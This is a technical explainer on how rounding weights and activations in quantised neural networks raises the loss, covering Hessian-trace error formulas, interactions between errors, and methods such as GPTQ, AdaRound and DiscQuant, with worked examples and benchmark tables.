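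The trace formula contains the dot-product formula. In a layer that uses each weight once per example, a weight's diagonal entry in the Hessian is the average, over examples, of its squared input times the curvature of the loss with respect to the output it feeds. Rounding a weight therefore raises the loss more when its inputs are larger or when this curvature is higher.

Suppose one layer has a Hessian trace of 400 and a rounding step of 0.02, while a second has a trace of 50 and a step of 0.1. The predicted rises in loss are 0.0067 and 0.0208, so the second layer contributes about three times as much despite its lower curvature. Adding one bit per weight halves a layer's step, which quarters its contribution. Adding that bit to the second layer cuts the total from 0.0275 to 0.0119, whereas adding it to the first cuts the total only to 0.0225.

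*Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem* (Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this result for perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss. A layer's relative error is the sum of its squared rounding errors divided by the sum of its squared weights. The rise in perplexity is approximately a weighted sum of these relative errors, with one fixed coefficient per layer. The coefficient is half the layer's trace, computed for perplexity instead of the loss, times the layer's mean squared weight. It does not depend on how the weights are rounded, so an engineer can measure it once and use it to compare many grids.

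### The floating-point version

On a floating-point grid, the error variance is roughly a constant s² times the squared weight. Putting this in place of Δ²/12 gives

expected squared output error = s² × Σ E[(wₖxₖ)²]

The error now depends on the squared products of weights and inputs, so a small weight adds little error even if its input is large. The loss formula changes in the same way, and Volkova and colleagues derive an expected rise of ½ s² times the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, each multiplied by the square of the corresponding weight.

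We can try this on the four-weight model by multiplying the positive values of the 4-bit floating-point grid by 0.25, which gives 0.125, 0.25, 0.375, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.5. Three of the weights round to the same values as before, but 0.15 now rounds to 0.125 instead of 0.25. The squared products add up to 3.13, and s² is about 0.0113 for one fraction bit, so the predicted error is 0.0353. The actual error is 0.0279. Most of the difference comes from using an average value of s², since using each weight's local step instead gives a prediction of 0.0286.

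The formula becomes easier to test as a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the mean square of the exact output. Whalen and colleagues divide it by the sum of the mean squared products and call the result the participation factor, κ. If the products are uncorrelated and average zero, κ is 1. It is higher if they reinforce one another, up to the number of inputs, and close to 0 if they nearly cancel. With both weights and activations rounded, the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels is

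10 log₁₀ κ + C, where C = −10 log₁₀(s² for the weights + s² for the activations)

κ depends only on the network and C only on the format, so the law predicts that a given format has the same C for every layer of every model.

### A test on six language models

In September 2026, Whalen and colleagues published a test of this prediction on six language models, from GPT-2 with 124 million weights to Qwen3 with 32 billion. They recorded the inputs to individual matrix multiplications while the models ran at full precision. They then rounded the weights and inputs, and compared the resulting product with the exact one. They took 3,968 samples in each of two floating-point formats. The first was an 8-bit format with three fraction bits and one scale for the whole matrix. The second was a 4-bit format with one fraction bit and one scale for every 16 values.

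For the 8-bit format, the predicted constant C was 28.51 dB and the measured median was 28.42 dB. The two differ by 2% in mean squared error, and the prediction has no parameters fitted to the data. The medians for the six models lay within 0.27 dB of each other. Individual matrices varied more, typically by about 1 dB, so the predicted mean squared error for a single matrix is often wrong by about 25%.

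The prediction for the 4-bit format was less accurate. Two fewer fraction bits should lower the ratio by 12.04 dB, but the measured median difference was 13.24 dB, so the 4-bit mean squared error was about 32% larger than the law predicts. The researchers point out that the two formats also differ in how many values share a scale. The 4-bit grid probably contributes too, because its spacing stops shrinking near zero, which makes the relative error of small values larger than the law assumes.

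The test supports the step from weights to outputs for one matrix at a time. It gave each matrix exact inputs and compared only that matrix's output, so it did not measure how errors build up across layers or how much they raise the loss.

### Why rotations help integer grids

Engineers often transform the weights before rounding them, in a way that would leave the network's output unchanged at full precision. A rotation mixes the weights that feed an output and mixes the inputs in the same way, so their exact dot product stays the same. Take the weights 1.75, 0.10, −0.20 and 0.15. One rotation adds and subtracts all four in different combinations and halves the results, giving 0.90, 0.65, 0.95 and 1.00. The largest weight falls from 1.75 to 1.00, so the step of a symmetric 4-bit grid shrinks from 0.25 to 0.143. This reduces the variance of the rounding error on every weight by two-thirds.

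The rotation leaves the sum of the squared weights at 3.135. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the floating-point law depends only on this sum, so it predicts no benefit from the rotation. Otherwise a rotation can change κ, but not necessarily for the better. Whalen and colleagues found that a random rotation would lower κ by 3% to 15% in the median layer of four language models, because training had produced weights and inputs that reinforce each other more than random ones do.

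Rescaling channels also affects integer and floating-point rounding differently. In *Same, Same But Different*, Meller, Finkelstein and colleagues (2019) scaled up the weak channels of one layer and divided the matching weights of the next layer by the same factors. On an integer grid, where the strongest channel sets the step size, this lets the weak channels make better use of the available steps. It has no effect in the floating-point law, because multiplying an input and dividing its weight by the same number leaves their product unchanged.

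The law correctly predicts the direction of the effect on accuracy but not its size. Whalen and colleagues ran four models at W4A4 in two floating-point formats, and a random rotation lowered the average score on five benchmarks in all eight cases, by 1.4 to 5.9 points. For Qwen3-8B in NVFP4, the fall in κ should have raised the mean squared error by about 12%, but the accuracy lost to 4-bit rounding doubled, from 5.9 to 11.8 points.

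### Why the best setting stops short of the optimum

Some transforms raise κ, but there is a limit to how far. If the weights vary most in the same directions as the inputs, the limit is D × tr(C²) ÷ tr(C)², where C is the matrix of average products of the inputs and D is the number of inputs. The limit is 1.85 for the inputs of the four-weight model. It is 1 for uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, so transforms cannot raise κ in that case.

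An earlier method, WUSH, uses a transform that brings κ to its ceiling under these assumptions. Whalen and colleagues' method, KBBQ, applies only part of the same correction. On Qwen3-4B at W4A4 in NVFP4, κ rose steadily from 73% of its ceiling with none of the correction to 100% with all of it. The benchmark average rose from 65.2 with a quarter of the correction to 65.6 with half and 66.4 with three-quarters, then fell to 64.5 with all of it. The original model scored 70.7, and 4-bit rounding without any transform scored 63.9. On a 3-billion-weight Llama model, half the correction worked best.

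According to the law, the full correction should have performed best, so at least one of the law's assumptions must fail in practice. Whalen and colleagues suggest three explanations. First, the law assumes that the errors for each value average zero, but real systems round to nearest, which can give many errors the same sign. Second, it assumes that errors are uncorrelated, but values that share a scale may have correlated errors. Third, the transform relies on averages estimated from a limited sample of data. This last explanation looks weak, because increasing the sample from 256 to 65,536 tokens changed the full correction's score by at most 0.6 points. No experiment distinguished between the other two.

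Stopping early also has only a modest advantage. About 60% of the 1.9-point gain on Qwen3-4B came from one benchmark of school mathematics problems. Still, KBBQ beat the full correction in seven of the eight combinations of model and format.

### Using the formula to assign bits to layers

If each layer adds its own amount to the loss, an engineer can choose where to spend a limited number of bits. In October 2026, Volkova and colleagues published a method for doing this during quantisation-aware training. Q-PACE works as follows:

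1. It adds random Gaussian noise to the weights of one layer and measures the rise in loss. Repeating this at three to ten noise levels gives the rise per unit of error variance, an estimate of half the layer's trace.
2. It assumes that the error variance of a layer is proportional to 4⁻ᵇ for b bits, and so predicts the rise in loss for each available format.
3. It picks one format per layer to minimise the total predicted rise, subject to a limit on the average number of bits per weight.
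4. Training continues with these formats until the next round of measurements.

The researchers compared Q-PACE with two other ways of allocating the same number of bits. Nvidia's recipe keeps the last layers at 16 bits, and SNIP scores the layers using gradients. The table gives the final test loss for language models of four sizes. The two smaller models could use 4-, 6-, 8- and 16-bit formats, while the two larger ones could use only 4- and 16-bit formats.

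| Weights in the model | Average bits | All 4-bit | All 8-bit | Nvidia's recipe | SNIP | Q-PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 5.5 | 2.886 | 2.848 | 2.880 | 2.867 | 2.858 |
| 500 million | 5.5 | 2.693 | 2.657 | 2.688 | 2.673 | 2.664 |
| 800 million | 6.0 | 2.616 | 2.581 | 2.607 | 2.605 | 2.602 |
| 4 billion | 6.5 | 2.278 | 2.251 | 2.270 | 2.270 | 2.266 |

Q-PACE had the lowest loss in every setting the researchers tried. Its best result was on the 500-million-weight model, where it used 6.5 bits per weight and closed 81% of the gap between 4-bit and 8-bit training. But the differences are small in absolute terms, and the results for the two largest models come from single training runs. On the smallest model, repeated runs varied by about 0.001.

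For the 500-million-weight model, the predicted and actual losses across different assignments had a correlation of 0.98. This shows that the formula ranks the assignments well, but the correlation would be just as high if every predicted rise were doubled. When Volkova and colleagues used the errors they had measured on the rounded weights, the loss rose by only about half as much as predicted. With the 4⁻ᵇ approximation, the predicted and actual rises were nearly equal. The overestimate may have occurred because these networks were trained with rounding, and so had adapted to their particular errors in a way that they could not adapt to random noise.

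Assigning bits this way also works on networks that are already trained. Malinovskii and colleagues measured their coefficients for Llama 3.1 8B by adding noise at 15 levels to each layer. At 16 bits, the model's perplexity on a collection of Wikipedia articles was 5.61. At 3.25 bits per weight, their best grid gave a perplexity of 6.64 when every layer had the same number of bits. Choosing the number of bits for each layer lowered this to 6.39.

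### When the gradient is not zero

The trace formula leaves out the gradient term, which can be nonzero for the one set of errors that rounding produces. *Align, Then Correct* (2026), a paper on repairing heavily rounded language models, notes that existing methods drop this term because they assume the model has converged.

In the noise model, the typical size of the gradient term is Δ/√12 times the gradient's length. This equals the trace term when the gradient's length is 0.14 × Δ × tr(H). For the four-weight model that threshold is 0.23, and with 8 bits over the same range it drops to 0.014. If training had stopped early, with a slope of 0.1 along the first weight, rounding would move that weight by −0.08 and the gradient term would change the loss by −0.008. The total rise would then be 0.0106 instead of 0.0186. With a slope of −0.1, the rise would be 0.0266.

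*Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral* (2025) gives evidence that the gradients of real language models are large enough to matter. The researchers moved the weights only part of the way towards their rounded values. When the weights moved 1% of the distance or less, the gradient term alone predicted the change in loss quite accurately. If the gradient had been zero, the Hessian term would have accounted for most of the change at such short distances.

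The gradient term is more persistent if the errors do not average zero, for example because of clipping. *Quality-Constrained Routing over a Fixed Pool of Quantized Mixture-of-Experts Instances* (2026) derives that, at bit width b, errors that average zero raise the loss in proportion to 4⁻ᵇ, while a systematic shift adds a term proportional to 2⁻ᵇ, which can dominate over the range that people measure. Rounding the same network at several bit widths and comparing the rises in loss can help detect such a shift. If each extra bit halves the rise instead of quartering it, a systematic shift is a likely cause.

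*A Unified Hessian-Guided Framework for Post-Training Quantization* (Toftrup, Federici and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by predicting the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of the loss. This divergence measures how far the rounded model's output probabilities are from the original model's. It is zero for the original weights and can never be negative, so its gradient at those weights is exactly zero. Its drawback is that any change in the output counts as damage, even one that lowers the test loss.

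### When the steps are too large

The expansion describes the loss near the original weights, and at 2 or 3 bits the rounded weights may be too far away for it to be accurate. Malinovskii and colleagues compared predicted and measured perplexity for Llama 3.1 8B on many grids between 2 and 8 bits. The predictions were close to the measurements above about 3 bits and diverged from them below that.

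In their published scores, the formula starts to fail just above this limit. On one type of grid, the cross-entropy loss rose by 0.052 at 4.26 bits per weight and by 0.238 at 3.25 bits. Removing one bit thus multiplied the increase by 4.5, whereas the trace formula predicts about 4.

*Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral* found that the second-order prediction was inaccurate for the fully rounded weights and improved as the weights moved back towards their original values. The paper's explanation is that billions of small errors add up to a large total distance from the original weights. This need not contradict the good predictions above 3 bits, because Malinovskii and colleagues fitted their coefficients to losses measured with realistic amounts of noise. The coefficients therefore probably include some of the higher-order effects that derivatives at the original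 weights would miss.

For coarse grids, noise measurements at the intended error size are therefore a safer basis for prediction than derivatives. *SignRoundV2* (2025), which presents a method for rounding language models to very few bits, similarly says that second-order scores give "only a relative trend". Such scores can still help to decide which layers need more bits.

The 3-bit limit applies to one language model, and other networks can fail at higher precision. Cohen and colleagues rounded only the weights of several image models to a 4-bit floating-point format. The compact classifier MobileNetV2 lost 97% of its original accuracy, while ConvNeXt-Tiny and three other models lost less than 5%.

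The bound in *BARQ* has a separate term for the difference between the true Hessian and its approximation. This term shrinks with the square of the rounding errors, as does the predicted rise in loss, so smaller rounding steps do not reduce the relative error from the approximation. If the estimated Hessian trace is 30% too low, the prediction is about 30% too low at any bit width.

### When later layers change the error

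The dot-product formula covers only the output of one layer. Meller and colleagues calculated the error after a second layer, in a simplified network without nonlinear functions. The first layer's mean squared error reaches each output of the second layer multiplied by the sum of the squared weights it passes through. Rounding the second layer's own weights adds more error. The product of the two layers' errors also contributes, but the researchers neglect it as too small to matter in most practical cases.

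Real networks put nonlinear functions between the layers. The most common, ReLU, leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Zhou and colleagues point out that ReLU acts linearly on small errors unless they push a value across zero. Larger errors push values across zero more often, and then doubling the error in a layer no longer doubles its effect on the final output.

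The full Hessian accounts for later layers because it contains second derivatives of the final loss. The size of the error at one layer's output is a much weaker guide to how much the loss will rise. Toftrup and colleagues rounded the layers of a 1-billion-weight Llama model at W4A4 and compared several measures of local error with the change in the model's final probabilities. The size of the error in a layer's output correlated only weakly with that change, but weighting the error by the sensitivity of the final output strengthened the correlation.

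For the same reason, a method that reduces the output error of each layer does not necessarily minimise the rise in loss. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) points out that the theorem of Malinovskii and colleagues concerns errors in the weights, not in the outputs. The two measures agree within a layer only if its inputs are uncorrelated and have equal mean squares. They disagree in the four-weight model, where the third weight has the largest rounding error but the first causes most of the rise in loss.

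## When errors in different weights interact

The inputs of the four-weight model have been uncorrelated so far, so the total damage was the sum of the damage from each rounding error. In a real layer, many inputs rise and fall together. An error in one weight can then reinforce an error in another, or cancel part of it.

### Why interactions cancel on average

Suppose two weights, i and j, feed the same output. Their off-diagonal Hessian entry Hᵢⱼ is the average product of their inputs, weighted by the curvature of the loss with respect to that output. In the second-order formula, their rounding errors eᵢ and eⱼ together contribute Hᵢⱼeᵢeⱼ to the rise in loss. If the inputs tend to have the same sign, this term increases the loss when the errors have the same sign and reduces it when they have opposite signs.

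In the uniform noise model, this contribution averages zero however large Hᵢⱼ is. The errors are independent, so the average of eᵢeⱼ is the average of eᵢ times the average of eⱼ, both of which are zero.

For one set of errors, the interactions can still be large. If an output has many inputs of equal variance and every pair of inputs has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the total interaction is about 1.4ρ times the predicted rise, and adding more inputs does not reduce it. With ρ = 0.5, it is about 70% of the predicted rise. But a layer with 4,096 outputs has 4,096 separate sets of errors, and averaging over them reduces this to about 1%. The trace formula can therefore be accurate for a whole layer even when its inputs are strongly correlated, as long as the errors are independent.

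### The four-weight model with correlated inputs

Now suppose inputs 1 and 3 have a covariance of −1.6 (a correlation of −0.8) and everything else stays the same. Rounding to nearest gives the first weight an error of −0.08 and the third an error of +0.10. Their interaction adds 2 × (−0.08) × 0.10 × (−1.6) = 0.0256 to the mean squared error.

We could instead round the third weight, 0.15, down to 0. Its error would then be larger, at −0.15, but would have the same sign as the first weight's error. The two weights' inputs usually have opposite signs, so the effects of the errors would largely cancel.

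| Third weight | Sum of squared terms | Interaction | Rise in mean squared error | Uniform noise prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 (nearest) | 0.0372 | +0.0256 | 0.0628 | 0.0326 |
| Down to 0 | 0.0497 | −0.0384 | 0.0113 | 0.0326 |

Rounding the third weight away from its nearest value, instead of to it, cuts the increase in loss by 82%. The result is the best of the 16 ways to round the four weights up or down. The uniform noise model predicts an increase of 0.0326 for both roundings, because it uses only the step size and the trace of the Hessian, which are the same for both.

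Replacing Δ²/12 with the measured squared errors gives the sums of squared terms in the table, which wrongly rank the second rounding as worse than the first.

### A hundred random roundings of one layer

Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2020), in *Up or Down?*, showed how much this choice can matter in a real network. They rounded only the first layer of ResNet-18 to 4 bits, using the same grid throughout, and measured accuracy on ImageNet.

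| Rounding of the first layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.68% |
| To nearest | 52.29% |
| Stochastic, mean of 100 draws | 52.06% |
| Stochastic, best of 100 draws | 63.06% |
| Every weight up | 0.10% |
| Every weight down | 0.10% |

Of the 100 random roundings, 48 beat rounding to nearest. This is surprising under the independent model, because stochastic rounding doubles the expected squared error and so should usually do worse. The errors from rounding to nearest probably happened to reinforce one another in this layer.

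Rounding every weight in the same direction reduced the network's accuracy to chance on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The errors then average half a step instead of zero, so their interactions no longer cancel. Each output of this layer combines 147 values from a small patch of the photograph, and neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. If the average correlation between those values were 0.5, rounding every weight up would produce about 220 times the output error that the uniform noise model predicts. The larger individual errors alone would make it only four times as large, and the interactions account for the rest.

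### AdaRound: choosing the roundings together

Trying random roundings is too slow for a whole network, since n weights can be rounded up or down in 2ⁿ ways. Nagel and colleagues therefore developed AdaRound, which works through the network one layer at a time:

1. It fixes the grid and allows each weight only the grid value just above it or just below it.
2. It runs about a thousand unlabelled images through the network to obtain typical inputs for the layer.
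3. It gives each weight an adjustable number between 0 (down) and 1 (up), and uses gradient descent to make the layer's outputs match the original ones. A penalty gradually pushes every number to 0 or 1.
4. It moves to the next layer, using the inputs that the already rounded layers produce.

Matching the outputs accounts for interactions between weights that feed the same output, because the squared output error contains all their cross terms. It leaves out interactions between layers and between weights that feed different outputs.

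With every layer of ResNet-18 at 4 bits, accuracy was 23.99% with rounding to nearest and 68.60% with AdaRound. Rounding to nearest lowered accuracy partly by shifting the average outputs. Correcting only that shift raised accuracy to 38.87%, about a third of AdaRound's gain. The rest of AdaRound's gain therefore came from reducing errors that vary from one input to another.

Choosing the roundings well also made the choice of range matter less. Min–max ranges gave an accuracy of 0.23% with rounding to nearest and 61.96% with AdaRound. Choosing the range to minimise the error in the layer's outputs raised these to 42.89% and 68.62%.

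### GPTQ: correcting the weights not yet rounded

AdaRound took ten minutes on ResNet-18, but in 2022 it was too slow for models with many billions of weights. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) presented a faster method that rounds the weights feeding an output one at a time. After each rounding, it adjusts the unrounded weights to cancel as much of the new error as possible.

In the four-weight model, GPTQ first rounds 0.83 to 0.75, which changes the output by −0.08x₁. Based on the covariance of x₁ and x₃, the best estimate of x₁ from x₃ is −1.6x₃, so the change in output is roughly +0.128x₃. GPTQ cancels this part by lowering the third weight by 0.128, from 0.15 to 0.022. The other two inputs are uncorrelated with the first, so it leaves their weights unchanged at this step. GPTQ later rounds 0.022 to 0 and ends up with the best of the 16 roundings.

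In general, if rounding weight q causes an error e_q, GPTQ changes each remaining weight j by

e_q × (H⁻¹)ⱼ_q ÷ (H⁻¹)_qq

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian for the weights not yet rounded, including q. This Hessian measures the squared error in the layer's output, so it needs only the average products of the inputs. Frantar and colleagues estimated these from 128 passages of web text. All the outputs of a layer share the same inputs, so GPTQ can calculate the correction factors once and use them for every output.

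The order of rounding can affect the error. If GPTQ starts with the third weight, it rounds 0.15 up to 0.25 and raises the first weight from 0.83 to 0.87, which still rounds to 0.75. The mean squared error then rises by 0.0628, the same as with rounding to nearest. However, Frantar and colleagues found that any fixed order works about equally well in large layers. A common variant starts with the weights whose inputs have the largest mean squares, which is the better order in this example.

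On OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, the researchers compared GPTQ with rounding to nearest on the same grids. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 8.34 before rounding. At 4 bits, rounding to nearest raised it to 10.54 and GPTQ raised it to 8.37, which correspond to increases in cross-entropy loss of 0.23 and about 0.004. At 3 bits, perplexity was about 7,300 with rounding to nearest and 8.68 with GPTQ.

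GPTQ's advantage over rounding to nearest was much smaller on BLOOM-176B, a model of similar size. At 4 bits, rounding to nearest raised perplexity from 8.11 to 8.37, while GPTQ raised it to 8.21.

### A trace formula for GPTQ

GPTQ's errors are not independent, but a modified trace formula can predict their average effect. Chen, Shabanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of LLM Quantization*, proved that GPTQ is equivalent to a known method for finding a nearby point on a lattice, a regular array of points. If nothing is clipped and the steps are small, the expected squared output error is

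Δ²/12 × tr(D)

where D comes from a standard factorisation of H. Each entry of D is the part of a weight's curvature that remains after the weights still to be rounded have compensated for its error.

When GPTQ rounds the first weight of the example before the third, the first weight's entry falls from 4 to 1.44. This lowers the trace from 6.25 to 3.69 and the predicted error from 0.0326 to 0.0192. In the reverse order, the trace is 5.61 and the predicted error is 0.0292. The predictions are still averages over many possible sets of weights. The actual errors for the two orders are 0.0113, well below the prediction, and 0.0628, well above it.

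With uncorrelated inputs, D equals the diagonal of H and GPTQ has no advantage over rounding to nearest. *QuIP* (2023) proved that the kind of correction GPTQ uses is optimal among methods that round one column at a time and correct each column with a linear function of earlier rounding errors. A method that also accounted for later roundings could do better.

GPTQ changes weights before it rounds them, so a weight can end up more than one step from its original value. The change can also push a weight outside the range of the grid, where it is clipped and the error bound no longer applies.

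### DiscQuant: limiting the change on each sample

AdaRound and GPTQ are both designed to preserve each layer's outputs, whether or not a change in those outputs affects the final predictions. *DiscQuant* (Chee, Backurs and colleagues, 2025) instead rounds the whole model with the aim of preserving its final predictions.

Training makes the average gradient small, but the gradient for a single text can be large. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average gradient had a squared length of 1.6, while the gradients for individual texts had an average squared length of 107. Rounding therefore raises the loss on some texts and lowers it on others, and these changes largely cancel in the average.

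DiscQuant tries to keep the change small on every text. In its theoretical version, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Each weight may move only between the grid values just below and just above it.
2. For each of m sample texts, the gradient for that text times the list of weight changes must equal zero. This gives m equations, which the original weights satisfy.
3. A model has far more weights than there are samples, so the weights can move in many directions without breaking any equation. The algorithm moves them in such a direction until one reaches a grid value, fixes that weight, and repeats.
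4. At most m weights are left between grid values, and the algorithm rounds these to nearest.

*Product-Aware Deterministic Rounding for Quantized Matrix Multiplication* (Sao, Miniskar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the third step with a single equation. The aim is to turn 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 into whole numbers while keeping their sum at 1.5. Moving 0.5 from the second number to the first gives 0.8, 0 and 0.7. Moving 0.2 from the third to the first then gives 1, 0 and 0.5, which leaves only the 0.5 to round.

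Keeping the first-order change small on a few thousand samples is useful only if it also stays small on new text. Chee and colleagues prove that it can do so when the gradients of different texts lie mostly in a few shared directions, and their measurements on real models support this assumption.

Storing a full gradient for every sample would take too much memory, so the practical version uses gradient descent. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and rounded models' predictions, plus a term that pulls each weight towards the nearer of its two grid values. To second order, this divergence is proportional to the average squared first-order change in the log-probability of the next token. Squaring that change produces cross terms between all pairs of weights, including pairs in different layers.

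The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when each group of 64 weights shares a scale. The standard errors are between 0.9 and 1.4 points.

| Model and bits per weight | Original | Nearest | GPTQ | DiscQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, 3.25 | 84.4% | 31.0% | 54.3% | 64.2% |
| Phi-3-mini, 4.25 | 84.4% | 64.4% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 3.25 | 77.0% | 10.8% | 56.3% | 58.3% |
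| Llama 3.1 8B, 4.25 | 77.0% | 70.6% | 74.6% | 74.9% |

DiscQuant and GPTQ both beat rounding to nearest in every row, and by a much larger margin at 3.25 bits. DiscQuant is clearly better than GPTQ only on Phi-3-mini at 3.25 bits. It also needs enough memory to run two copies of the model and train one of them.

Other researchers have modified GPTQ to take more account of the model's final loss. *G²PTQ* (2026) describes two such methods. FOEM adds a gradient term to GPTQ's correction, and GuidedQuant replaces the layer's Hessian with one derived from the final loss. The gradient may matter most at very low precision. *Align, Then Correct* examined Qwen3-4B at 2 bits after a correction based on the second-order term. In every layer, the further change indicated by the remaining gradient was larger than the correction already made.

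### Errors that fit the calibration data

Methods that choose the rounding from sample data rely on correlations in that sample, and new data may not share them. If inputs 1 and 3 of the four-weight model are uncorrelated in the new data, rounding the third weight down raises the mean squared error by 0.0497, compared with 0.0372 for rounding to nearest. Rounding down is better only if the covariance between the two inputs is below about −0.31.

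AdaRound was not very sensitive to the choice of calibration data in Nagel and colleagues' tests. Calibrating with photographs from two other collections lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by less than 0.2 points on average. DiscQuant and GPTQ were more sensitive. With both methods, adding mathematics problems to the calibration text raised scores on GSM8K but lowered them on a test of everyday physical reasoning.

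Sao and colleagues show that the correct way to summarise the inputs is to average the products of their raw values. The covariance, which first subtracts each input's mean, is correct only if the engineer also adjusts the constant added to each output. In their tests on small images of digits, using the covariance without that adjustment gave a higher median error on new images than rounding to nearest in all four settings.

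### When dropping the cross terms is justified

Many papers leave the interactions out. *Towards the Limit of Network Quantization* (2016) keeps only the diagonal of the Hessian. It conjectures that the off-diagonal terms often largely cancel because their signs differ, but does not test this because the full Hessian required too much computation. *FP8 Quantization* (2022) treats weights and inputs as independent to calculate the expected error of a product. *PTQ4ARVG* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops the cross terms when deriving scaling factors for image-generating models, on the grounds that errors from rounding to nearest are independent and average zero.

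This approximation is reasonable for comparing grids, scales or bit widths when the weights will then be rounded to nearest or stochastically. The choice of grid doesn't align the signs of the errors with the correlations between inputs, so the interactions should mostly average out over a large layer. The approximation is less safe for layers with few outputs, and when the errors mostly move weights towards zero, as with heavy clipping or very coarse grids.

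A method for choosing which way to round each weight must keep the cross terms. Without them, the predicted increase in loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each weight. Rounding to nearest minimises every term, so a method based on that sum cannot find a better rounding on the same grid.

Toftrup and colleagues combine both approaches. They first choose a transform of the weights by assuming independent uniform errors, because they do not yet know the final errors. They then choose the rounding using the full curvature, including the interactions. The transform is the best on average for independent errors, but it may not be the best for the coordinated rounding that follows.

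On a floating-point grid, the best rounding may move a weight beyond its two neighbouring grid values. Cohen and colleagues prove that this cannot happen on a 4-bit integer grid when the interactions are weak enough. Their 4-bit floating-point example has weights of 1.40 and 4.90, each with a curvature of 1, and an off-diagonal entry of 0.5. The best choice among the neighbours is 1.5 and 4, which raises the loss by 0.365. Rounding the first weight to 2 instead of 1.5 reduces the rise to 0.315, because the larger error in the first weight offsets more of the effect of the second weight's error of −0.90.

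### Which results the independent model can describe

Sao and colleagues directly tested the uniform noise model on synthetic data. They rounded lists of 1,024 inputs before multiplying them by known weights, which involves the same arithmetic as rounding the weights for known inputs. The median squared error was 0.90 times the model's prediction when they rounded each input to the nearest value, and 0.01 times the prediction when they chose the roundings together. The second figure is not typical of real networks, because the weights in this test made it unusually easy for errors to cancel.

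The independent model can therefore describe results from rounding to nearest on reasonably fine grids, such as the matrix products that Whalen and colleagues measured in six language models. It also describes experiments that add random noise to the weights, and stochastic rounding if the variance is doubled. In all these cases it predicts an average, and a single small layer can differ greatly from that average, as the first layer of ResNet-18 probably did.

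The formula cannot describe the published results of AdaRound, GPTQ or DiscQuant. For OPT-175B at 4 bits, it gives the same prediction for rounding to nearest and for GPTQ because both used the same grids, but the rises in loss differed by a factor of more than 50. For GPTQ without clipping, tr(D) can replace tr(H) when predicting each layer's output error. AdaRound and DiscQuant have no comparably simple formula, so the practical check is to run the original and rounded networks on data not used to choose the rounding.

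If one paper reports results for 4-bit integers with GPTQ and another reports results for 4-bit floating-point numbers with rounding to nearest, the difference may come from the rounding method rather than the number format. A network that loses little accuracy with GPTQ may still lose a lot with rounding to nearest.

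## Measuring sharpness

In the examples so far, the Hessian trace was given. For a real network, researchers have to estimate it from the loss or its derivatives. They also use other measures of sharpness, which can rank the same two networks differently.

### Four measures and what they predict

The Hessian trace predicts average damage, through the formula Δ²/24 × tr(H).

The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, λ, is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves upwards most. From a minimum of the loss, moving the weights a distance r in that direction raises the loss by about ½λr², the most that any move of that length can. *Learning from Loss Landscape* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation to write λ as roughly 2h/ρ², where h is the largest rise in loss within a distance ρ of the weights. Rounding n weights to the nearest points on a grid with spacing Δ, without clipping,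 moves the weight vector by at most √n × Δ/2, so to second order the loss rises by at most nΔ²λ/8.

The average rise in loss over many draws of random noise can be computed without derivatives. Q-PACE uses it to estimate each layer's trace, because the two measures agree when the noise is small. For larger noise, the average rise also includes higher-order effects that the trace misses. If the noise is drawn uniformly between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, the average rise is what the uniform noise model predicts without the second-order approximation.

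The fourth measure is the largest rise in loss when every weight may move by up to Δ/2 in either direction. These limits form a box around the original weights, which contains every result of rounding to nearest without clipping. Many papers use a ball instead. *SQuAT* (2022), for example, which trains low-bit versions of the language model BERT, defines sharpness as the largest rise within a given distance of the weights. A ball suits rounding poorly because it allows a single weight to move by the ball's full radius. For a million weights, a ball big enough to contain the box would allow one weight to move by 500 steps.

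The first and third weights of the four-weight model show how far apart the measures can be. With correlated inputs, their part of the Hessian has the rows (4, −1.6) and (−1.6, 1). With Δ = 0.25:

| Measure | Value | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | 5 | 0.0130 on average |
| Average rise under uniform noise | 0.0130 | 0.0130 on average |
| Largest eigenvalue | 4.69 | at most 0.0733 |
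| Largest rise within the box | 0.0641 | at most 0.0641 |

Rounding these two weights to nearest raises the loss by 0.0306. The first two predictions agree exactly because this loss is quadratic. The loss is highest at a corner of the box, where one weight moves up and the other down, each by 0.125.

The gap between the worst case and the average is wider in larger models. For the first layer of ResNet-18, with the correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier, the worst corner of the box gives about 220 times the average rise in loss. Rounding to nearest will almost never land near that corner by chance. The box for a large network has too many corners (2ⁿ) to check, so researchers search for the worst point by following the gradient. The search may miss that point, so a published worst-case figure is usually a lower limit on the true worst case.

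Ranking networks by their largest eigenvalue can also misjudge which one rounding will damage more. Suppose two networks have a million weights each. In the first, one eigenvalue is 100 and the rest are 0.001, so the trace is about 1,100. In the second, one eigenvalue is 10 and the rest are 0.01, so the trace is about 10,010. Rounding to the same grid should raise the second network's loss about nine times as much as the first's, although its largest eigenvalue is only a tenth as large. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues tracked both measures while training a language model with 160 million weights. The trace showed the clearer trend, and during learning-rate decay it rose along with the damage from rounding.

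### Estimating the trace

The Hutchinson estimator finds the trace without writing out the Hessian:

1. Draw a vector v with one entry per weight, each +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. Compute Hv. Software can do this by calculating the gradient, taking its dot product with v, and differentiating the result with respect to the weights.
3. Take the dot product of v and Hv, which gives vᵀHv.
4. Repeat with new random vectors and average the results.

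vᵀHv expands to the sum of H's diagonal entries, each multiplied by vᵢ² = 1, plus cross terms Hᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ with i ≠ j. The signs are independent, so the cross terms average to zero, for the same reason that interactions between independent rounding errors do.

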